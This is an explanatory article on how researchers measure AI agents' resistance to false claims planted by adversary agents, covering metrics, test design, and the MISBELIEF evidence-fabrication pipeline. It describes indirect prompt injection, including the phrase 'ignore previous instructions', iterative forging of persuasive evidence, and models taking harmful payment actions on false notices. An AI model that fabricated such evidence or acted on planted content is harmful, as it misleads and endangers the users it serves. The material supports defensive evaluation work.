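# Multi-agent evaluations of defence against AI-generated false claims

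## What these evaluations test and who takes part

A multi-agent evaluation of defence against false claims is a controlled experiment in which several AI agents share an environment and at least one tries to make the others believe something untrue. Some agents check claims, usually with a search tool. The rest read, talk to each other and decide whether to accept the claim. Researchers measure how many agents accept it, how quickly they do so, and how much the checking changes that number. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026. They combine older research on automated fact-checking and on discussions among groups of language models.

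### Agents, tools and evidence

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which software gives it a task, carries out the actions it requests, and returns the results as more text. Each request, such as to search for certain words or open a page, is a tool call, which the model writes in a fixed format. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, built an early fact-checking agent this way. Given a claim, it wrote a Google query, read short previews of ten results, and then either gave a verdict or tried another query, up to a limit of three. Newer agents can use more tools and take more rounds. The one in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can choose from four tools, including two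 search engines for scholarly papers and a tool that runs code, over up to eight rounds.

Retrieval picks a few documents from a large collection because they look relevant to a query. Relevance here means shared words or similar meaning, and a forged document can have both. Quelle and Bovet point out that fact-checking by retrieval tends to assume the whole collection is trustworthy.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and its evidence is whatever anyone offers or finds for or against it. Fact-checking systems typically label claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and often add a fourth label, "conflicting evidence". Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state in *OpenFC* that "not enough information" does not imply that a claim is false. This matters when claims concern invented things, because an honest search for an invented thing may find nothing.

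Ground truth is the answer that the experimenters treat as correct when scoring. They can take it from human annotators or professional fact-checkers, or build it into the experiment. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) built it into a story in which people move an object from place to place. Five agents each see part of the story, and their combined observations leave only one possible final location. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 540 claims of the form "this named thing belongs to that category" and made sure nothing in the real world fits any of them.

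In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few turns. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) presented the method as a way to reduce false statements, and debating models did better than single ones across its six tasks. The group's answer can be decided by a vote or a consensus rule. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both with groups of three, taking the last speaker's final answer as the consensus. "Benign" in their title means that no agent sets out to deceive; some have read a false passage and treat it as true.

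Agents answer in ordinary prose, so researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to read each text and answer a fixed question about it. Becker and colleagues had two judges decide, among other things, whether each passage in their collection contradicted the right answer. Agreement between the judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is too low to rely on one judge, and for the debates the researchers kept only passages that both judges had confirmed. People also audited 385 passages and found that 75.8 per cent faithfully conveyed the intended false fact.

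### Three roles and one round

The adversary is an agent instructed to get a chosen false claim accepted. It may fabricate evidence, such as studies, figures, quotations, documents or witness reports. The verifier is an agent assigned to check claims, usually with tools for searching and reading documents. An audience agent is assigned neither role, and the experiment measures its acceptance of the claim.

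For example, a fictional bridge authority keeps a public register showing that a fictional bridge passed its latest inspection. An adversary tells four audience agents that the bridge has failed inspection, and attaches a made-up engineer's report. A verifier can search the register. The experimenters know the truth for certain because they wrote the register. The bridge can't have appeared in any model's training data, so whatever the agents believe about it comes from the experiment.

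A round begins when the adversary posts the claim with its report. The verifier turns the claim into a query, finds the register entry, compares dates and details, and posts what it found. The audience agents read both messages and discuss them. Then each of the four accepts the claim, rejects it or stays undecided. An agent has accepted the claim if it recommends a detour because the bridge is unsafe, even if it never repeats the claim itself, but not if it quotes the report in order to dismiss it. The agents keep all of this in memory for the next round.

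The experiment by Yu and colleagues is the closest published match. It has one adversary, which they call a fabricator, and five other agents. In an opening round, only the adversary acts, sending messages and publishing articles on a simulated web. Ten ordinary rounds follow. In each, every agent searches the simulated web and sees the top three results, states a position that its neighbours read in the next round, and updates a private summary of what it has learned. Any agent that has accepted the false claim then publishes an article supporting it.

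Unlike in the bridge scenario, none of the five is assigned as verifier, so they all check for themselves. The background pages on the simulated web also never mention the invented things, so a search at the start may find support for the claim or nothing at all, but no refutation. An agent therefore has to notice that all the support comes from interested parties. In the bridge scenario, a competent search settles whether the claim is true, and the open question is whether the audience listens.

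Other designs assign the roles differently. Yan and colleagues make the adversary the agent that saw where the object ended up, so the agent that lies also has the best evidence. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) surveys simulators, some of which have language-model agents spread and counter misinformation in a population whose members are represented only by numerical opinions. Each member shifts its opinion only towards opinions already close to its own. Simulating a large population this way takes little compute, but its members cannot read or doubt an inspection report.

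### From fixed datasets to agents that search

Automated fact-checking developed around fixed datasets. The best known is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of them by negating them, swapping a name or making them more general. Other annotators, who did not see the original sentence, labelled each claim and marked the sentences that supported or refuted it. The dataset contains 185,445 claims, while earlier collections had at most a few thousand with usable evidence. A system got credit for a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if it also returned the right evidence, and the first baseline scored 31.87 per cent under this rule. *CFEVER* (2024) describes a follow-up task a year later in which participants wrote claims designed to fool existing systems but left the Wikipedia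 evidence unaltered.

In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) objected that such claims are artificial, and that datasets of real claims often contain evidence published after the claim, sometimes the fact-checkers' own article. Their dataset has 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from the open web and a label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Annotators could use only documents older than the claim, though search engines can get dates wrong. The researchers estimate that around 6 per cent of the answers in one part of the data still came from fact-checking sites. Around 60 per cent of the claims are false, because journalists choose dubious claims to check.

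All this work assumed that the evidence was honest. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) tested three leading systems with planted evidence. They used Grover, a language model that writes news-like text, to produce ten articles for each FEVER claim, and added these to the documents the systems could retrieve. Accuracy on claims that were false or undecidable fell from 71–76 per cent to 29–52 per cent. Adding random documents instead lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, so the content of the articles caused most of the drop. Accuracy fell far more on claims with no evidence either way than on claims that genuine evidence refuted. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) set out a taxonomy of such attacks, which includes hiding good evidence as well as planting bad evidence.

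*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to question answering systems, in which one component retrieves documents and another uses them to answer the question. False passages that made up about 0.1 per cent of the collection or less reduced the rate of correct answers by 14 to 87 per cent relative to its original level, depending on the system and how the passages were written.

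Meanwhile, fact-checking systems became agents. Wang and colleagues describe fact-checking as a series of decisions about what to search for, which page to open and when to stop, where each decision changes the evidence available for the next. Their agent can make up to 30 tool calls per claim, and the software blocks fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim. It averages 70 per cent accuracy across six datasets. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave agents written procedures based on the news agency AFP's guidelines, and the agents scored 69 to 77 per cent on AVeriTeC.

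### False information without a hidden instruction

Research on the security of agents that read the web for their users concentrated for some years on hidden commands. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves a sentence such as "ignore previous instructions" in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys it. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that the attacker does not need the command. Suppose an agent is looking for cheap airline tickets. One website offers them for £100 and tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. Another offers them for £100 and promises to refund 90 per cent after three days. The second site contains no instruction, but an agent doing its job well will buy there because the tickets seem cheaper, even if the promised refund is a lie.

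A filter that looks for commands finds nothing to remove on such a page, and wording is a poor guide to truth because false statements can read exactly like true ones. Making agents impossible to persuade would not help either, because an agent that learns nothing from what it reads is useless. Schlichtkrull concludes that agents must compare what they read with outside evidence and investigate its source, as fact-checkers do. He proposes a five-step pipeline: choose which claims to check, retrieve evidence, assess the sources, decide what to believe, and explain the decision to the user.

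To test the idea, he showed 19 models a false document in each of 60 scenarios, on subjects such as finance, health and charity appeals, and asked whether it belonged in a summary for the user. The models accepted between 61.7 and 98.3 per cent of the documents. They accepted 3.3 to 76.7 per cent when a sentence refuting the document was added, and 0 to 31.7 per cent when there was also a warning about the source. This is good evidence that the weakness exists but weaker evidence for the remedy, because the refutations and warnings were supplied and correct, whereas an agent in real use would have to find its own. The score also counts only false documents, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

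Schlichtkrull concedes that automated checkers are often wrong and that attackers can plant material in the sources they consult. Some frauds contain little to check, as when a swindler first spends months building a reputation for honesty. Still, the basic point seems right to the extent that agents act on what they read, and they have done so in at least one case outside the laboratory. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in China in which paid services filled the web with articles praising a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

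### Why accuracy on a fixed dataset cannot show spread

A fact-checking system's score on one dataset doesn't reliably predict how well it will do on another. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran the same systems on four datasets. The system that did best on biomedical claims scored 0.70 on them but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weighs all labels equally. Even a reliable score would still describe a system that labels claims without affecting the evidence the next reader sees. In a group, each agent's answer is part of what the next agent reads, which is how claims spread.

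Yu and colleagues asked ten models, each in isolation, about claims the researchers had invented, and the models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds in the network, the models accepted between 33.7 and 96 per cent. The models also ranked differently in the two settings. Qwen3-32B accepted none of the claims alone but 94.5 per cent in the network, averaged over three network layouts, whereas Llama-3.1-8B accepted the most alone (9.1 per cent) and 67.5 per cent in the network.

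The cause of the jump is unclear because the models in isolation had seen no fabricated articles, so the comparison mixes the effect of reading false evidence with the effect of talking about it. An exposure-matched baseline, in which the same number of agents read the same false material but answer without talking to each other, separates the two effects. Becker and colleagues used such a baseline and found that when one agent in three had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among three agents that had not talked.

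Accuracy also doesn't measure whether anyone heeds the checker. In Schlichtkrull's test, GPT-4.1 passed along 45 per cent of the false documents although it had a correct refutation available. A verifier that always finds the register entry would score perfectly on a dataset of bridge claims, even if the four audience agents went on believing the engineer's report.

Even a score for the whole group can hide different kinds of failure. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, a majority of the agents other than the key witness found the object's true location in 72.5 per cent of runs when everyone was honest, and in 14.17 per cent when that witness lied. About half of the failures under deception ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended with no majority or with "unknown". Both count as wrong answers, although they could lead to different actions. For example, four agents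 who are sure that a bridge has failed will close it, while four who can no longer tell may send for an inspector.

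## Deciding whether an agent has accepted a claim

To count the agents that accepted a false claim, researchers need a rule for deciding when an agent has accepted it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies how a single planted error moves through a team of agents working on a task, gives a good one. Under its rule, an agent has adopted the error if its output entails the claim, meaning that the output can't be true unless the claim is. An agent has also adopted the error if it relies on the claim, even without stating it, so that its conclusion or action would no longer hold if someone removed or negated the claim in the material the agent had read. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

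### Why counting words does not work

Suppose a researcher tries to save time in the bridge scenario by searching the audience agents' messages for the words "failed inspection".

| Message | Contains the words? | Accepts the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge has failed inspection, so avoid it. | Yes | Yes |
| The engineer's report says the bridge failed inspection, but the register records a pass. | Yes | No |
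| It isn't true that the bridge failed inspection. | Yes | No |
| Inspectors found the crossing unsafe. | No | Yes |
| Send the school bus by the northern road until the repairs are done. | No | Yes |
| Send the school bus by the northern road, which is shorter. | No | No |
| I can't tell whether the report or the register is right. | No | Undecided |

The keyword search finds three acceptances among the seven messages, which is the correct total, but only one of the messages it flags is an actual acceptance. It wrongly flags two messages and misses two acceptances, and the total is right only because these errors cancel. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that the coding is sound. The errors usually won't cancel, because agents quote and deny the claim more often once a verifier is active, so a keyword count can rise while acceptance falls.

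Xie and colleagues themselves use literal matching in one place, to fit their mathematical model of how errors spread. They plant a random, meaningless codeword and mark an agent as "infected" when its output contains exactly that string. This gives a clean signal, but it measures copying, because the codeword makes no claim that an agent could believe.

A better tool is an entailment model, a program that reads two texts and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. Xie and colleagues tested several on human-labelled statements, most of them from real agent logs. A score based on shared words was right 11.5 per cent of the time. Two dedicated entailment models reached 71.2 and 82.7 per cent, and the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini reached 78.8. The task was to compare new statements with established facts, so these figures don't measure how well the same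 models would judge whether an agent has accepted a claim. But shared words mislead in both tasks for the same reason.

Silent reliance is the hardest case, because the message about the school bus contains no trace of the claim. The researcher can apply the removal test literally, by running the agent again on the same history without the adversary's messages and checking whether the bus still takes the northern road. A model's output can vary from run to run, so the test needs several runs with the adversary's messages and several without them.

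The test can also misclassify agents. An undecided agent that sends for an inspector would not have done so without the claim, so a strict reading would count it as persuaded. It makes more sense to ask whether the action is reasonable only if the claim is true, or also if the claim might be true. Conversely, an agent that believed the claim but had another good reason for a detour would still recommend the detour without the claim, so the test would count it as unpersuaded. Xie and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no code can also miss agents that only partly accept a false premise.

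### Verdicts, ratings, votes and actions

The simplest measure is to ask each agent whether the claim is true. Yes-or-no answers are easy to score and compare, but they miss changes in belief that are too small to change the answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, used a graded score for this reason. They made 4,800 false claims from real news articles, had language models fabricate evidence for them, and asked seven models to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Qwen2.5-32B's average rating of the most subtle claims rose from 1.90 without evidence to 3.69 with the fabricated evidence.

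Wan and colleagues report that fabricated evidence raised graded belief scores by 93.0 per cent on average, but this percentage means little because it depends on the number the scale starts from. The score for Qwen2.5-32B rose by 94 per cent on their scale, and would have risen by 199 per cent if the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

Which model appears more susceptible also depends on whether one compares final scores or changes in score. Wan and colleagues found that the larger Qwen2.5-72B ended with scores 4.8 per cent higher than the 32B version, and took this as a sign that larger models can be more susceptible. But the larger model was less sceptical to begin with, and its scores rose less at all three levels of difficulty. On the most subtle claims, its score rose from 2.56 to 3.85, an increase of 1.29 points against 1.79 for the smaller model. The smaller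 model is therefore the more susceptible of the two when judged by how much the evidence changed its scores.

Stated confidence is a number the agent attaches to its own answer. It can distinguish an error the agent is sure of from one it is unsure of, but only if the number reflects the evidence. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) put one false article at the top of an agent's first search results in an artificial web of thousands of articles. They asked the agent for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. Accuracy collapsed while confidence stayed high, so high confidence in that experiment did not show that an agent had checked anything.

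A majority vote shows what the group decides but not how many agents the adversary persuaded. The verdict is the same whether three or all four of the audience agents think the bridge has failed. An agent may also vote with the others to settle the matter even though it would answer differently in private. Researchers who want the group's verdict should still record every agent's individual answer, preferably before the vote.

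Another test is whether a false claim changes an agent's decisions, which are closer to what people care about. Wan and colleagues gave models 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after showing them fabricated evidence. GPT-5's advice changed in 29 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6 per cent, and cautious advice often gave way to riskier advice. Some answers would change between two runs anyway, so these figures should be compared with the rate of change between repeated runs without new evidence. An agent can also accept a false claim without changing its decision. For example, it may believe that a bridge has failed but still recommend crossing it if the alternative is worse.

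The last measure is whether an agent will repeat the claim to others. This matters a great deal in a network, but it is a poor guide to belief. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, point out that a person may share a lot of false content simply because they share a lot of everything. The same problem arises with agents instructed to pass on news. In the simulated web of Yu and colleagues, the rules required any agent that accepted the claim to publish an article supporting it, so publication could not show whether the agent was willing to spread the claim.

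### Deceived, wrong or undecided

If a question about the bridge is yes-or-no, the only wrong answer is the one the adversary wants. An agent can also give wrong answers that nobody intended when the question is open, such as when the last inspection took place. Answers to open questions therefore belong in four groups: correct, the adversary's target, wrong in some other way, and "unknown". Only the target answers count as acceptance. Some of these would occur even without an adversary, so the experiment needs a run without one to find out how many.

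In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, a planted article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent. Their judge receives a list of the planted claims so that it can recognise a deceived agent, but the main result is accuracy, which doesn't distinguish an agent that repeats an invented statistic from one that gives up. In one case, the model o1 made ten tool calls and then reported that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the answer. It failed the question, but it didn't repeat a planted claim. GPT-5 also answered 34.9 per cent of questions wrongly with no planted article. The 47-point fall therefore shows that the article did great damage, but not how often GPT-5 believed it.

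Leaving out the undecided answers creates a different problem, because the acceptance rate can then rise without any more agents accepting the claim. Suppose 30 of 100 agents accept a claim, 30 reject it and 40 are undecided. The acceptance rate is 30 per cent of all agents, but 50 per cent of those that accept or reject the claim. If a verifier then moves ten agents from rejection to doubt, the second figure rises to 60 per cent while the first stays at 30 per cent.

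Models also tend to refuse to judge some kinds of claim more often than others. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B declined to rate the credibility of 28 of 956 news items, and 27 of those 28 were false. The researchers excluded these items. This had little effect because there were 490 false items in total, but excluding refusals could make a model that refused more often look much more gullible than it was.

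Treating every outcome without the false claim as a success is just as misleading. Xie and colleagues tested a filter that checks each message between agents and replaces unsafe ones. The filter kept the planted error out of the final product in 79 per cent of runs, but the product was both free of the error and usable in only 11 per cent of runs.

### The formulas

In what follows, a judgement is one agent's response to one claim. The acceptance rate is a simple share, which researchers should calculate separately for true and false claims:

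A = judgements that accept the claim ÷ all judgements, including undecided ones

Belief shift is the average change in a graded score when the same agent rates the same claim before and after exposure:

Belief shift = mean of (score after − score before)

If scores drift even when there is no adversary, the shift in a group without one has to come off this figure.

Discernment compares the two acceptance rates, where A(true) is the rate for true claims and A(false) the rate for false ones:

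Discernment = A(true) − A(false)

Guay and colleagues recommend discernment, the difference between acceptance of true claims and acceptance of false ones, as the main outcome for studies of misinformation. Where there are no yes-or-no answers, they recommend using average ratings. They argue that a test with only false claims can't distinguish someone who recognises falsehoods from someone who distrusts everything. They also advise reporting acceptance of true and false claims separately, because the same discernment can come from accepting more of both or less of both.

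Measuring discernment requires claims that are actually false, which are harder to obtain than they seem. Kanaan and colleagues had language models write thousands of "misleading" stories about recent events. Two annotators checked 150 of them and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell true from false from a general readiness to say "true". It assumes that every claim strikes the agent as more or less plausible. True claims are more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The agent accepts anything above some threshold. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies this to news: accepting a true item is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm.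 The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is d', and the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is c:

d' = z(A(true)) − z(A(false))

c = −½ × [z(A(true)) + z(A(false))]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d' of 0 means the agent can't tell true claims from false ones. A negative c means a bias towards accepting claims, and a positive c means a bias towards rejecting them. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* uses the same convention. If an agent accepts all or none of the claims of one kind, z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of claims accepted and 1 to the total before calculating the share.

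For stated confidence, the standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between a stated probability and what turned out to be the case:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

In this formula, p is the probability the agent gives to the claim, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. An agent that calls a claim false with 90 per cent confidence has given the claim a probability of 0.1. This conversion is easy to get wrong when the prompt asks for confidence in the answer. The formula can also score the agent's answers, with p as its confidence in the answer and o as 1 if the answer is correct. An agent that is right 18 per cent of the time and always states 80 per cent confidence then scores about 0.53, more than twice the score of an agent that always states 50 per cent.

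Shah and Ozgur also report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An agent can have a low error without being able to tell true claims from false ones. For example, if half the claims are true, an agent that gives every claim a 50 per cent chance of being true has an error of zero.

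### When scepticism looks like discernment

Imagine testing a verifier on 100 false claims and 100 true ones.

| | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 40 | 15 |
| True claims accepted | 90 | 60 |
| Discernment | 50 points | 45 points |
| d' | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 | 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.39 |

Acceptance of false claims fell by more than half, but the agents also rejected 30 more true claims. Their bias shifted from accepting claims to rejecting them, and they got no better at telling true claims from false ones. They may have got worse, but if the judgements are independent, the fall of about 0.25 in d', which measures how well they tell the two apart, has a standard error of about 0.29 and could easily be chance. The change in c, which measures bias, is about six times its standard error.

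The verifier can still be useful. It prevents 25 false acceptances per 100 false claims and causes 30 wrongful rejections per 100 true claims. If true and false claims are equally common, the verifier is worth having when accepting a false claim does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. A town might well judge that this is so for claims about bridges. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state how they weigh the two harms before the experiment. They also note that true news is far more common online than false news, which makes a general loss of trust more harmful.

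Discernment also has a weakness, because it changes with the threshold even when ability does not. An agent with the same d' of 1.53 but a c of 1.5 would accept about 23 per cent of true claims and 1 per cent of false ones. Its discernment would be 22 points instead of 50, although it tells true from false equally well.

Ratings make this worse because the gap between the average ratings of true and false items also depends on how raters use the scale. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) worked through an example with a seven-point scale, keeping the bell curves for true and false items one standard deviation apart. The gap was 1.00 point when raters spread their answers across the scale and 2.18 points when they mostly used 1 and 7. Two language models that differ only in how readily they give extreme ratings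 could easily produce different gaps for the same reason.

Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it varied by only 0.019 across the cases they worked through. It requires graded ratings, whereas d' can be calculated from yes-or-no answers if the bell-curve assumption holds. It is sensible to collect ratings where possible and always publish the two acceptance rates, from which readers can calculate the rest.

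Studies of people have had this problem too. *Bad News* is an online game meant to make players more resistant to fake news, and some early studies found that it improved discernment, as measured by differences in ratings. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains how a change in response bias alone can look like a benefit, depending on which items the researchers choose. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) found no evidence that the game helped people distinguish true from fake Indian headlines.

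Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for doing so. A short warning about misinformation cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's rate of harmful actions from 29 to 7 per cent, but also cut its rate of legitimate actions from 89 to 48 per cent. If an action counts as acceptance, discernment (the difference between the two rates) fell from 60 to 41 points and d' from about 1.8 to 1.4, while c rose from −0.3 to +0.8 as the model became more reluctant to act on notices of either kind.

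The two measures move in opposite directions for Llama-3.1-8B. The warning cut harmful actions from 75 to 53 per cent and legitimate ones from 96 to 78, so discernment rose from 21 to 25 points while d' fell from about 1.1 to 0.7. Because acceptance of legitimate notices was close to 100 per cent without the warning, d' depends heavily on a few cases and on the exact shape of the assumed curves. Neither measure alone should decide whether the warning helped.

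### Whether a stated belief is a belief

The same warning made all five models better, as measured by AUC, at rating legitimate notices above false ones. This included Gemini-3.6-Flash, whose actions became worse at distinguishing the two. The opinion a model gives when asked can therefore differ from what it does with a payment tool, and it is unclear which of these, if either, counts as belief.

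The scores in Wan and colleagues' study are numbers that a model writes when a prompt asks how credible a claim is, given the accompanying evidence. Wan and colleagues describe these scores as showing shifts in the model's internal beliefs, but a model could read the prompt as asking how well the evidence supports the claim, and properly answer 4 on that basis. Kanaan and colleagues more carefully describe their ratings as expressed judgements, not internal beliefs.

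The credibility ratings deserve some weight because they predicted whether the model would act in four of the five models. In those four, each additional point on the scale multiplied the odds of action by between 2.3 and 16.9.

The argument against using ratings is that models often acted on false notices they had rated low. Depending on the model, 27 to 99 per cent of the false notices it rated 3 or lower still led it to take the harmful action. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request for passwords or payments but acted on 48 per cent of the false notices about schedules and procedures, which it gave an average rating of 1.70. Adding obvious signs of a scam to notices lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced the rate of harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

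Actions are also an imperfect measure of belief. The user in these trials had explicitly asked for the action, and an employee who doubts an invoice may still pay it because the boss said so. When the user instead forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it, the rate of harmful actions after a low rating fell from 67 to 27 per cent. Obedience therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap between ratings and actions. The models also had too little information to check some of the false schedule changes, and the scoring did not distinguish acting with a warning to the user from acting without one.

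An evaluation can judge whether an agent has accepted a claim without deciding whether the agent believes it. A familiar view in philosophy is that to believe something is to be disposed to speak and act as though it were true. This view is hard to apply when words and actions conflict, as they often do for the models in these experiments. The definition of acceptance from Xie and colleagues instead concerns what an agent asserts or relies on in its output, and other agents in a network see only that output. An agent that calls the engineer's report dubious and then closes the bridge has relied on the claim, even if it doesn't believe it.

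There is good reason to measure behaviour as well as stated belief, but the order of the measurements matters. Kanaan and colleagues found that leaving out the credibility question raised the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for requests involving passwords or payments. Because asking the question reduced harmful actions, an evaluation that asks every agent for its opinion in every round will tend to underestimate how often agents act harmfully when nobody asks.

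Researchers can copy a software agent, together with everything it has read so far, then ask one copy whether the bridge has failed and have another plan the school bus's route. Neither copy's answer affects the other, and the experiment continues from a third copy that has received no question. With people, researchers would have to question one group and observe another.

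## The adversary: false claims with fabricated evidence

An acceptance rate for false claims means little unless the claims are known to be false. It also depends on how hard the adversary tried, because a verifier that rejects a crude forgery may accept one that another model has reviewed and revised three times.

### Where certain falsehoods come from

Researchers can distort a verified news story, invent a world, alter one event in a logical story, or use statements that a program can check.

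Distorted news is the closest to what agents encounter outside the laboratory. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn real articles into false claims, such as a warning that a solar eclipse could disrupt mobile phones across Latin America for hours. However, a claim that differs from its source only in emphasis may be misleading without being untrue. Kanaan and colleagues had this problem with their generated stories. Wan and colleagues report expert ratings of their evidence but no human check that the claims are false. A model may also have seen the original story in training, so it could give the false claim a low rating from memory without scrutinising it.

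An invented world avoids both problems, and it let Yu and colleagues vary how plausible a claim was while keeping it false. In four Qwen models, acceptance fell only from 97.8 per cent for the most plausible claims to 82.4 per cent for impossible ones. The drawback of an invented world is that the agent has no knowledge of its own to check the claim against.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) uses a small invented world in which each item has one of three colour codes, and the conversation contains a record giving the wrong one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong code in all 60 trials in which ordinary text supplied it. Bronder accepts that this can be competent work, because the model's task was to find the code and nothing in the conversation contradicted the record. An invented world is a better test of gullibility if the agent could find the truth,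 as it could from the register in the bridge scenario.

In a logical story, such as the object-moving stories of Yan and colleagues, the truth follows from the events even if a witness lies. But these stories contain no forged documents or publishers with reputations, so they can't test whether an agent checks its sources.

Programs can check some statements exactly. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked models questions about tables of data, such as whether a market indicator was above 42.6, and recomputed the answers from the tables. This method can produce any number of questions without disagreement between annotators, but few claims that people care about are so simple. A question's wording can also reveal the correct response. Aggarwal mixed these questions with unpredictable ones about the future, which models should decline to answer. The word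 "will" appeared in all the unpredictable questions and none of the others, so a program that only looked for that word would have got a perfect score for declining the right questions.

### True claims to match the false ones

A test of discernment needs true claims as well as false ones, and the two sets should match in subject, wording and kind of evidence. If only the false claims come with an engineer's report, an agent can score well by distrusting every engineer's report.

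Even a test set with some true or answerable items can reward giving the same response to every question if the mix of items changes. Aggarwal set a target of 42 points in advance for one measure of truthfulness, then found that declining every question would have scored 50 on the final set. Evaluators can easily address this by calculating what such strategies would score and publishing those scores next to the result.

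Bronder's experiment shows why a test of defences against false claims should also include correct ones. When a record arrived as the result of a tool call, Claude Opus 5 adopted its code in 14 of 24 trials with a wrong record and 11 of 12 with a correct one. After Bronder added a wrapper that marked the record as unchecked, the model adopted 15 of 24 wrong codes and 3 of 12 correct ones. A test with only wrong records would have made the wrapper look useless, but it appears to have done harm by making the model adopt fewer correct codes. The groups are small. The wrapper also reordered the record, so the experiment can't show whether the marking or the reordering mattered.

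### How MISBELIEF produces its evidence

Wan and colleagues built the MISBELIEF test from their distorted news. Three agents, all running GPT-4.1, produce the evidence. A planner drafts three pieces of evidence for a false claim. A reviewer checks each piece and flags conflicts with well-known facts. A refiner then revises the piece to remove the conflicts and returns it to the reviewer. This repeats until the reviewer approves the piece or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

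The 4,800 claims come from 200 articles in each of eight subject areas, with three claims per article. Easy claims openly contradict known facts, medium ones mix accurate context with invented details, and hard ones stay close to the article but shift its logic or omit something important. The published count of seven models includes Qwen-turbo twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. GPT-5's average belief ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

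| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| First drafts | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| After one round of revision | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

The first drafts hardly changed GPT-5's ratings, and made it slightly more sceptical of the medium and hard claims. Most of the increase in its ratings came after one round of revision. After three rounds, GPT-5 rated only 25.6 per cent of hard claims at 3 or lower, down from 95.3 per cent without evidence. Ratings rose by an average of 93.0 per cent across models, a figure that would differ if the scale started at 0.

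It is unclear how much of the jump comes from the reviewer's criticism, because the kind of text also changed. The drafts were comments of about 23 words, while the evidence after three rounds averaged 51 words and read more like news. Wan and colleagues did not test longer, news-like evidence that no reviewer had seen.

Comparing Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning is cleaner, because the model is the same. Its average rating of hard claims rose from 2.09 to 3.36 without reasoning and from 2.03 to 4.05 with reasoning. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model prioritises consistency with the evidence it is given over knowledge from its training. That would explain the result, but they did not test it.

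The effect also occurs with claims that a model didn't write. Wan and colleagues took 250 false claims from 16 existing collections of real misinformation and generated evidence for them in the same way. GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.65 to 3.02 after three rounds.

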